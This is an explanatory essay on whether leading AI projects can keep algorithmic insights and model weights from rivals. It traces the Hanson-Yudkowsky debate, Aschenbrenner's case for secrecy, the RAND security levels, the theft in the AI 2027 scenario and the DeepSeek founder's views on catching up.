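# Can a leading AI project keep its key insights from leaking to rivals?

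## What can leak, and the 2008 debate over whether it would

An AI project keeps its lead only as long as its rivals cannot learn, copy or steal whatever put it ahead. If a lead lasts for years, one company or government might dominate the technology. If it lasts for weeks, several projects will probably reach each new level of ability at about the same time, and a project that slows down to test its systems loses its lead almost at once. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in 2008, well before today's kind of AI system existed, and AI companies, security researchers and governments still disagree about it.

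Algorithmic insights, model weights and capabilities can all leak. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train AI that gives better results from the same computing power, or compute. It becomes an algorithmic secret when its discoverer withholds it. Some insights fit into a sentence or two, so they can leak through a conversation or an employee who changes jobs. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A rival has to get hold of the file, but can then run the model without understanding how it was made. Capabilities can leak even if the insights and weights don't. A rival who can question a model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

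The 2008 debate was mostly about insights. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued through November and December on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and some of the comments. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that it would matter enormously. They disagreed about what Yudkowsky called "foom," a local takeoff in which one project rapidly gains capability and leaves all other projects far behind. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

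### Hanson's case from history

Hanson had laid the ground that June. Hanson (2008), in *History of Transition Inequality*, asked how much the first movers had gained at each earlier jump in the rate of growth. At the origin of modern humans they gained nearly everything: at a few points, a few thousand individuals at most gave rise to everyone now alive. The first farmers did less well. In Europe, Africa and Bali, incoming farmers seem to have supplied 20–50% of the later population, and the rest came from locals who picked up the new techniques fast enough to survive. For industry he started from Western Europe's share of world population in 1500, about 18%, and guessed that no more than half of people today descend from those Europeans. He concluded that the pioneers of industry had multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5. (Half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8, but the inputs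 are rough anyway.)

The number of descendants is an odd measure of a lead. Hanson granted that Western Europe had gained more in income, and one commenter objected that the inequality that matters is one of power. That objection seems right for the present question, because Western Europe colonised much of the world before others caught up industrially, and people fear a temporary lead of that kind from an AI project.

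Hanson's explanation is more useful than the figures. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), posted the next day, he gave three possible reasons why first movers had gained less each time. First, fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a head start has less time to compound. Second, competitors have come to depend on one another over larger areas, which is why Britain did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe despite starting the industrial revolution. Third, lineages have become better at sharing information, which lets others copy a new trick and survive, whereas without sharing the trick spreads only as its owners displace everybody else.

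Hanson also used this last reason in the debate. One of his early posts, "Friendliness Factors", lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the best design, and shared standards narrow it further by making leaked information easier to use. "Lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens it. He thought farming and industry had produced much less inequality than the rise of our form of life, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

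Hanson's clearest example of a barrier to leaks is the one between humans and chimpanzees. He wrote in a comment that once the ancestors of humans had stumbled on the key innovations in the brain, there was hardly any way to pass them to chimpanzees, since useful genetic information rarely crosses between species. The innovations could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, imitation and communication have since limited what anyone gains by being first, even across barriers of language and culture. Hanson therefore asked Yudkowsky what barrier would similarly keep a leading AI project's innovations from its rivals.

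A commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* had already suggested that AI code kept on its owner's server is much harder to reverse-engineer than farming and industrial methods, which outsiders can usually work out from what they see. This argument from secrecy is a fair reply to Hanson's historical cases, because none of them involved a technology that its owner could use at a distance without showing it to anyone. Yudkowsky gave a different answer.

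### Yudkowsky's barrier: AIs that cannot use each other's improvements

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that an AI's improvements would stay with it because other AIs would be unable to use them. He started from the state of the field in 2008, when nobody could buy a standard database of what he called cognitive content, meaning things a system has already learned, and plug it into a new program. Chess programmers could share records of games, but each program had to learn from that raw data itself.

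He thought that even two AIs running the same code would have trouble sharing what they learned. If each saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, and from then on their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. They might construct a common language with a fair amount of work, but this would be far harder for AIs with different architectures, or basic designs. Changes to source code would also be hard to share, since it is much easier to alter one's own program than to adapt the alteration to somebody else's.

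Abstract insights were the exception. Yudkowsky allowed that sufficiently sophisticated AIs might trade them, but he thought this trade would begin too late to stop the leader from pulling away from its rivals. He argued that an AI able to understand another's insight, see what it is for and build it into its own code can already do AI theory, and that the fast phase begins at about that point. He added that people could not take part in the trade anyway, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

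He also didn't expect outsiders to have time to respond. He compared the situation to a nuclear reactor slightly past the point of runaway, where neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. In "True Sources of Disagreement" he pointed out that a week, which sounds short to a person, is long enough for processors of the day to carry out about 10^15 operations one after another.

This barrier comes much more from incompatibility than from secrecy. Even if the leading project in Yudkowsky's scenario published its improvements, rivals could make little use of them. Hanson therefore had to argue that AI systems would become compatible, because pointing out that people share secrets would not answer Yudkowsky.

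He did so three days later in "Shared AI Wins". Hanson wrote that nearly every new technology first appears in a wide variety of forms, then converges on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes are among his examples of abandoned forms. As people learn what works, the popular approaches become entrenched, competitors turn to small variations on them, and anyone who keeps to an unusual standard is marginalized. He argued that the architectures at AI conferences were incompatible because academics earn credit for papers and have little reason to make their systems work together, whereas commercial programmers try much harder to match standards and share code.

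Hanson also expected AI to need a great mass of detailed content in addition to a good structure, as a cell or a developed economy does. Groups that share standards can build up that content together by pooling their improvements. He wrote that "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups."

Hanson was closer to right about which way the field would move, though he gave no reason why standards must settle before a takeoff starts. But once every project builds on the same architecture, a rival can use the leader's ideas immediately, so the leader has a much stronger reason to hide them. Neither man explored this complication.

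### Shulman and the value of a monopoly

That incentive also came up when the debate turned to brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Hanson expected them to arrive before hand-coded AI. In "Emulations Go Foom" he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He argued that once an emulation cost less to run than a skilled worker's wages, some project would start selling them, because the revenue would be irresistible even if selling risked more leaks.

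Shulman disputed this in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". A project with the only affordable emulation can run thousands of copies of its own best engineers and have them improve the design. While no one else can do this, each dollar it spends on research buys far more than a competitor's dollar. Selling the technology would give up that advantage. Intellectual property rights are insecure, so the design would leak, and competitors would fill markets that the project could have had to itself. A firm that cared only about profit would do better to wait and keep improving its product in private.

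The project could also earn money while it waited. Shulman imagined emulations producing music, games and books for sale online without ever leaving the project's machines. Yudkowsky remarked that many software companies already kept their source code private and sold services. AI companies now do much the same when they sell access to a model but keep its weights private. This protects the weights, but it gives customers the outputs needed for distillation.

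Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that a firm using its emulations for its own research gives up the rent they could have earned, so owning them is like owning any other form of wealth and brings no special advantage in research. Miller added that a competitor with a worse design but good long-term prospects could raise all the capital it needed. Capital lets a competitor pay for a long search for the better design but does not reveal it, and Shulman's argument depended on only one firm having that design.

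The two sides were closer than they sounded on whether secrets can be kept at all. Shulman noted that firms commonly protect technical secrets for at least a few months, and gave Google and the investment firm Renaissance as examples. Armies have kept many secrets for much longer when the people involved believed in the cause. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets are never kept, only that human projects leak far more to one another than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. That modest claim allows for a project keeping a secret for several months, so the main question is what the project could do in that time.

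### How many insights, and how quickly

Hanson identified the same issue in "Wrapping Up", where he called locality "the real sticking point". He divided an AI system's features into architecture (the most important and least modular) and content (the many small, modular ones). If AIs improve mainly by gathering content under common standards, the whole industry may grow very fast, but it is hard to imagine one project pulling far ahead. A local takeoff therefore depends on how powerful architecture is, how many architectural insights there are to find, and how quickly a project can find them.

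Hanson imagined an AI finding twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its effectiveness and so gave it just enough power to find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought this nowhere near enough to take an AI from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world, though he did not say what would be enough. He also saw no evidence for such a series of insights. In the AI research he knew, he found endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas, in systems that had far too little content.

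Yudkowsky's main evidence came from biology. A human brain is similar in design to a chimpanzee's and has only about four times the volume, yet humans can do vastly more. He inferred that modest changes in design can bring enormous returns. Hanson replied that a factor of four in volume fell far short of showing that natural selection had escaped diminishing returns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had exhausted himself trying to trace why he believed that so much of the AI problem would depend on large insights.

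A simple calculation, with invented numbers, makes clear how much depends on the pace of discovery. Say the leading project finds an insight that doubles its effectiveness every t weeks, rivals learn each insight d weeks after the leader does, and they discover nothing for themselves. At any moment the rivals lack the insights of the last d weeks. There are d/t of those, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

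2^(d/t)

If the delay d is twelve weeks and the leader finds an insight every four weeks, it holds three that its rivals lack and is 8 times as effective as they are. If it finds one every week, it holds twelve and is 4,096 times as effective. The first case resembles Hanson's world and the second Yudkowsky's, even though secrets take equally long to leak in both. So two people can agree about how well laboratories keep secrets and still disagree about whether a leader could pull far ahead of its rivals.

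The lead in this example is also temporary. If the leader gets Hanson's twenty insights at one a week, it has all of them after twenty weeks, and its rivals have them after thirty-two. The advantage halves every week from week twenty until it is gone. A factor of 4,096 is therefore decisive only if the leader can use it during those few months to do something that rivals cannot undo once they have caught up. Yudkowsky's incompatibility barrier would remove that time limit, because rivals could not use the insights they heard about.

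The assumptions favour the leader. Real rivals also make discoveries of their own, and many insights give much less than a doubling.

### Bostrom on lag and takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the question its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares two lengths of time. The first is the lag between projects, or how long a rival takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. The second is the takeoff, or how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the typical lag, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else starts. If it is much longer, several projects will probably be going through it at once.

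The leader stands to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought a few months' head start in strong superintelligence might be enough, since the leader could use that time to stop its competitors. He did not think this strictly required a fast takeoff. Past a point he called the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and he expected progress to accelerate from there. In the calculation above, that means t shrinks while d stays constant, so the same delay becomes a growing lead. But d might shrink too, because rivals with capable AI of their own might also learn, copy and steal faster.

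Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, addressed the common objection that an intelligence explosion confined to one AI in one project is unrealistic because innovations spread by trade and theft. He argued that one faction might still gain control of the world in a soft takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He described this as an argument by analogy to historical cases. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he restated the original argument in a better form, explained the flaw and revised his overall view. His cases don't establish that a short lag can matter more when everything moves faster, though that idea doesn't depend on them.

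### How the predictions have fared

Readers who have since scored the 2008 debate disagree about the result, partly because neither man made many checkable predictions. Hanson's view has held up much better on compatibility, the point most relevant to leaks. The field converged first on neural networks and then largely on one kind, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. An improvement to the transformer can help systems that handle text, speech or images, whoever builds them. Engineers routinely adapt what one network has learned to a new task. They can even combine two models that started as copies of the same one by averaging their weights, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems think in different languages.

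Yudkowsky is still partly right. Averaging two models works when they share a starting point and some early training, but it generally fails for models that different companies have trained from scratch. Developers also train many new models largely from scratch.

Yudkowsky's record on the other questions is mixed. He was right to dismiss Cyc, a project Hanson admired that entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand, since today's leading systems use almost nothing from it. He was also right to expect AI before brain emulations. But he expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and progress over the following decade relied on enormous increases in compute. The need for compute also affects how much a leak matters, because an insight is less useful to a rival that lacks the chips to exploit it.

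Content is the hardest item to judge. Hanson argued in 2008 that an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity had already learned, and language models fit that claim, since they learn from an immense body of human writing. But in the same post he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which is close to how developers train those models. In 2017, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players without studying any human games. Hanson thought it weak evidence because his view had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools.

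None of this settles whether one project could pull far ahead of the others, because Yudkowsky placed the fast phase at the stage when AI systems do AI research themselves. But architectures are now so similar that incompatibility does little to keep an insight from spreading, so his conclusion has to rest on secrecy, speed and the difficulty of catching up, a subject he later wrote more about. His 2008 argument also had a gap from the start. He accepted that raw data passes easily from one system to another, and expected AI developers to share data and let each system do its own learning. But a model's answers are also data, so a rival can learn from them even if its own model has an entirely different design.

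## The case that secrets can be kept, and what it would take

### When one missing insight is enough

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for a lasting lead depended on AI systems being unable to use each other's improvements. In 2021 he made an argument that works even if they can, in reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a gradual takeoff. Christiano had reasoned that before anybody builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world almost as much. By that reasoning, a rival slightly behind the leader is almost as powerful.

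Yudkowsky replied that two projects can have similar technology but very different capabilities. A system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the capability of a system with all 20. He again used the example of chimpanzees, which he said have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but less than 10% of the effect on the environment. The first nuclear reactor was almost the same machine an hour before it went critical, but at that point it produced hardly any power.

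In Hanson's example of twenty insights that each double effectiveness, a rival who lacks one of them is half as effective as the leader. If capability has a threshold, the same rival may have almost no capability. A project could then leak nearly everything and stay ahead, provided it kept secret the insight that took it over the threshold. This is perhaps the best argument for secrecy, since it doesn't require a leakproof laboratory. But the project has to know which insight to guard, and that insight may be as easy to pass on as any other.

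Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. He later guessed that important innovations would cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2, or maybe 10, but not 100. The evidence from language models mostly supports him so far, since they have improved through more compute and many refinements, but a threshold could still lie ahead.

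The 2008 argument about incompatibility might apply again once AIs make the improvements themselves. If an AI redesigns itself in a few days, perhaps nobody at the company will understand the changes well enough to repeat them elsewhere. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view depended on this scenario, which he rejected. He expected AIs to improve AI through something like ordinary research, which firms can share, and pointed out that AIs that write code use much the same tools and styles as human programmers. Even if he is wrong, a rival that cannot copy the improvements might still steal the AI that made them.

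### Secrecy at MIRI and OpenAI

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It worried that safety research might turn up ideas that would help people build dangerous systems sooner. It also thought that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. Little seems to have leaked, but MIRI was small, its staff shared its worries, and there is no sign that any intelligence service was interested in its findings. By the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that the research was not succeeding.

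OpenAI became secretive more gradually. In its founding announcement in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. Within weeks its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, privately told his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as powerful AI came closer. In its 2018 charter, the company predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method out of its technical report. It gave both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more, because withholding the details serves both. By July the newsletter SemiAnalysis had published what it presented as GPT-4's architecture, training data and costs. OpenAI did not confirm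 the account, but if it was right, those details had stayed secret for about four months.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping such secrets in *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024. He starts with what algorithmic insights are worth. On his estimate, they improve the efficiency of compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. If rivals learn nothing from the leader, a lead of L years is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

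10^(L/2)

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could defend their secrets. He put the advantage at 10 to 100 times the compute, which corresponds to a lead of two to four years. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, which is about the advantage a single year of insights would give.

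He thought that some insights might be worth even more. Developers were running short of text to train on, and he expected the next big advance to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and from data that models generate. A rival without these methods would be stuck however many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner argues that earlier insights spread widely because, until a couple of years before he wrote, developers published nearly everything, so a competitor only needed money and chips. The leading companies had since stopped publishing their advances, and he expected them to pull away from everyone else.

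He also thought that the secrets could be protected. Probably only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of a breakthrough, and the company can vet and monitor them. Quantitative trading firms show that this can be done. People in that business told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their edge. His historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged reluctant colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission. The secrecy began in time to cover Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite would probably work in a reactor. German physicists got a worse result with graphite and relied on scarce heavy water, although the cost of purifying graphite also influenced that choice.

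Aschenbrenner judged that AI companies were hardly trying to protect their secrets. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, background checks barely existed, and a spy could learn a lot at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

### How well the argument holds up

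The rate of progress is sound enough. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar figure: between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. But the figure of 10 to 100 times depends on rivals being years behind when left to themselves. By the same formula, a six-month lead is worth only a factor of 1.8. The argument therefore shows what a long lead would be worth, but not that secrecy would create one.

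The claim about dozens of people covers implementation details. Aschenbrenner granted that more people need to know the basic idea, which can be enough to start a competitor in the right direction. Some ideas also become visible as soon as a product appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

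Even so, cutting the number of people greatly reduces the chance of having a spy among them. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at a leading American AI company are passing secrets to China, roughly the rate of spies on the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the probability of at least one is 99% among 1,000 people, 63% among 200 and 14% among 30. The real figures could be higher, because spies aim for the most useful posts, or lower, because vetting removes some of them.

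The trading firms are a weaker precedent than they look. Many of them pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months or years, but California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, enforces almost no such agreements. AI companies also have to worry about foreign intelligence services, whereas trading firms are usually protecting their secrets from other firms.

The prediction's 24-month window ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't fully judge the prediction, because a good spy leaves no public trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, so China had the kind of method Aschenbrenner hoped to keep from it within eight months of his prediction. This is evidence that the idea spread, but not that anyone stole it.

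In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) criticized the essay's timeline and its talk of a race more than its case for secrecy. Much of his evidence is out of date, including a best model score of 43% on abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. His warning about policy still matters. Leaders who believe the contest is existential and nearly over can justify almost anything, including shutting out foreign researchers, which would stifle the collaboration that safety work needs.

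Aschenbrenner conceded that companies cannot keep out a determined state. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of a decisive model if that were its first priority. Getting the risk below 10% would take something like a government project, with isolated data centres, security clearances and the threat of prison for leakers. He admitted that hackers have stolen from governments too, including 22 million security-clearance files from the United States, but he took comfort in his belief that China was not yet trying its hardest.

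Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made similar remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code, that people were surely trying to steal them, and that they might be succeeding, and he asked the American government for more help. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that only people who need to know about Anthropic's "compute multipliers", insights that make training more efficient, are told about them. Amodei has a commercial interest in protection from competitors, but admitting that thieves may already be succeeding does not help his company.

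### RAND's five levels

The protection a project needs depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of operation each should withstand. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, and its levels have become the field's common scale.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources of the attack | A typical protection at this level |
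|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
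| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, and a single gap can undo them, because an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy of a file however well the first is guarded. By definition, a level 4 system can "likely" stop most of the attacks it is meant for, while a level 5 system need only "plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

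Companies generally don't publish their security level, so the available assessments are outsiders' estimates. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met level 3. In April 2025 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights, mainly because around 1,000 employees could work with the weights in their daily research, and thought Google might be at level 3. A month later Anthropic announced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but did not claim to stop the most capable states. The top level was still being defined in 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared. The leading companies seem to be around levels 2 and 3, which leaves them exposed to a serious effort by a state.

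### A large file and a short conversation

The large size of model weights greatly helps the defender. Dean assumes a file of about 2 terabytes. If a company limits outgoing data to 0.77 megabytes a second, a thief who uses the entire connection still needs a month to get the file out. That limit allows well over 100,000 words of text a second, though a popular service may need more. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits would cripple legitimate use. A 2-terabyte drive also fits in a pocket, so the upper security levels add guards, device bans and searches.

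Such a limit cannot protect an insight. Dean assumes that losing 1 kilobyte of recent secrets, less than a page of text, would matter, and that much would pass through the same connection in about a thousandth of a second. (He puts the difference between the two tasks at around a million times, but by his own figures it is 2 billion.) The thief also does not need the connection, because an employee can remember a kilobyte.

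Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give insights a separate scale of five levels, on top of the protection for weights. They held a workshop with 20 experts and list 44 ways to steal an insight. Six of these are new to their framework, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and learning from former employees. The experts worried most about leaks through people. The team also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism central to the transformer could have leaked at a party, though it was among the most valuable insights.

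Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing the research so that few people know more than their own part. At level 2, the project simply shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, bans on personal devices for research, and monitoring for insiders. Level 4 restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, and uses deliberate misinformation to trace leaks. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and staff may have to live on site.

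### What secrecy costs

These measures slow research. Protecting insights slows it more than protecting weights does, because it restricts what people may say to one another. Researchers wait for approvals, repeat work other teams have done, and miss the connections between projects that often lead to new ideas. Safety research may suffer more than most, since much of it requires wide access to the strongest models.

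Aschenbrenner argued that tight security is worth the slowdown it causes. In his argument, a company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to a competitor that does not, but a country whose companies all accept it keeps an edge at 90% of the speed, which is better than having everything stolen. This compares perfect secrecy with total theft and leaves out how fast rivals progress by themselves. If tight security stops every leak and slows the leader by 10%, a rival that moves at 60% of the leader's original speed without any leaks falls a further 0.3 years behind each year. A rival that moves at 95% gains 0.05 years each year, and the leader would have done better not to slow down.

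Nobody seems to have measured the slowdown, and at levels 4 and 5 it could be far above 10%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who wanted strict measures mostly accepted that they were burdensome, and that those who stressed the burden mostly accepted the need for security. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified the burden. The case for the first two levels, which add little burden and would make casual theft harder, is much stronger than the case for rebuilding a laboratory along military lines to protect an advance that others will find within months.

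### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes what happens if security lags behind capability. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its competitors by 3 to 9 months and uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. China, which has fallen behind in software, steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in early 2027.

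Dean, who wrote the security forecast behind this part of the story, found strong agreement in anonymous polls at security workshops that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. He expected the leading companies to reach level 3 security for weights in 2026, which would not stop a state, and level 4 only in response to the theft. He thought going from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year with top-priority government help. He expected secrets to take longer to protect, with full protection only in 2028. He forecast that the number of people with privileged access would fall from about 2,000 to 200 and then to around 100 during 2027, as AI takes over research. The small circle that Aschenbrenner wanted becomes practical in this forecast mainly because the company no longer needs most of its researchers.

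To run a stolen model, the thief needs chips and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief does not get the methods that produced the model, or the insights the leader finds afterwards. Stealing an ordinary model is therefore a one-time gain that loses value with the leader's next release. Agent-2, however, can do AI research, so China can use it to look for its own insights. In the scenario, China has about as much compute as one top American company, which is enough to make good use of the model but not to match the whole American industry. Some readers thought it naive to assume that a state able to steal one model would not also steal its successors. The scenario's pace partly justifies the assumption, because an operation that takes months can succeed only a few times before the decisive models arrive.

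As of December 2026, the predicted date of the theft is still just ahead, so nobody can score that prediction yet. The forecast that secrets would be weakly protected through 2026 looks about right. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still described the measures for level 3 as steps that leading developers could "likely begin implementing today". The forecast has done worse on China. It predicted that the Chinese government would start merging the country's AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but the companies still compete with one another, and several still let anyone download their weights.

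## The case that insights spread anyway, and how far rivals trail

### Catching up without stealing anything

The case for secrecy assumes that rivals stay behind if they cannot get the leader's insights. A memo that circulated inside Google in early April 2023 rejected this assumption. It was titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI" (a moat is an investor's word for an advantage that keeps competitors out). Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it.

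Sernau's evidence was a burst of work by hobbyists and universities. Meta had announced a language model called LLaMA in late February without publishing its weights, and somebody leaked them within a week. Outsiders then improved the model, typically for about $100, by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. By early April, people who compared a model called Koala with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau thought secrecy was hopeless because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors and taking what they knew with them, and because outside research would make any remaining secrets less valuable.

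The hobbyists started from weights that Meta had paid to train, which weakens this evidence. Their cheap add-ons changed how a model answered more than what it could do, and votes on everyday conversation are a poor test of difficult work. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, said he believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. Sernau also expected small models to win and customers to refuse to pay for restricted ones. But Meta's current open-weight model has 816 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights file), about 63 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models he praised. Companies that sell controlled access also increasingly dominate the American market. He was more accurate in predicting that free models would stay close to the best ones.

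Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made a more careful version of the argument in July 2024. An interviewer asked him whether others would quickly copy an architecture that DeepSeek had just published. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang answered that closed source gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's secrecy can't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's own advantage was its team, which builds up know-how and a culture capable of innovation. He also said, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost."

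The architecture he was asked about is a good example. It cuts the memory a model needs for attention to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. A young researcher had the idea after reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed, and a team then spent months getting it to work. A rival that overheard the idea at the start would still have needed most of those months to get it working.

Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones, with a factor of two from weaker architectures and training methods and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a fourfold gap amounts to a lead of about 14 months. The gap is far smaller than the 10 to 100 times that Aschenbrenner hoped secrecy would secure, although Liang could not see what American companies were keeping to themselves.

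His account of the team partly supports the opposing case that a project can keep its insights. If an advantage lies in what a group has learned by working together, it won't leak through one conversation, and a company may keep it as long as those people stay.

In 2026 someone leaked a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors, parts of which The Low Down translated. Liang has not confirmed it. In the transcript, he still describes the gaps between developers as a matter of time and cost, and says the American lead is mainly in high-quality annotated data, meaning examples that skilled people have labelled for training. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on this, and he expected Chinese companies to handle it fairly well within a year. He said the bottleneck was time, not money, though he had said earlier in the meeting that DeepSeek could not afford as much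 annotation as its American competitors. If he is right, much of the lead consists of what Hanson called content. Nobody can leave with all that data in their head, but any rival can build its own by paying enough people for long enough. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang expects America to stay ahead in capability for now.

### When a rival's AI can find the same thing

A secret can also lose its value because a rival's AI rediscovers it. Cryptography is the current example. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the American government about weaknesses they found in cryptographic methods, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement of 5 December,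 the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

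Her argument holds even if nothing leaks. If one company's model can find a weakness, a rival's model of similar ability can probably find it too, and once the rival hears that weaknesses exist, it knows the search is worthwhile. The finding then stays secret for roughly as long as the rival's models trail. Even so, a few months of secrecy are worth more here than they are for an insight about training, which would still be useful to a rival after the delay. Defenders can use those months to replace the vulnerable methods, after which the secret is of little use to an attacker.

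### If spies will get in anyway

In July 2024, as Meta released the weights of its largest Llama model, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage and that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" (quoted by Siegler). (At one byte per parameter, Meta's 816-billion-parameter model would fit on a 1-terabyte drive.) He added that most technology companies do little to make theft harder. He therefore thought that keeping models closed would leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without.

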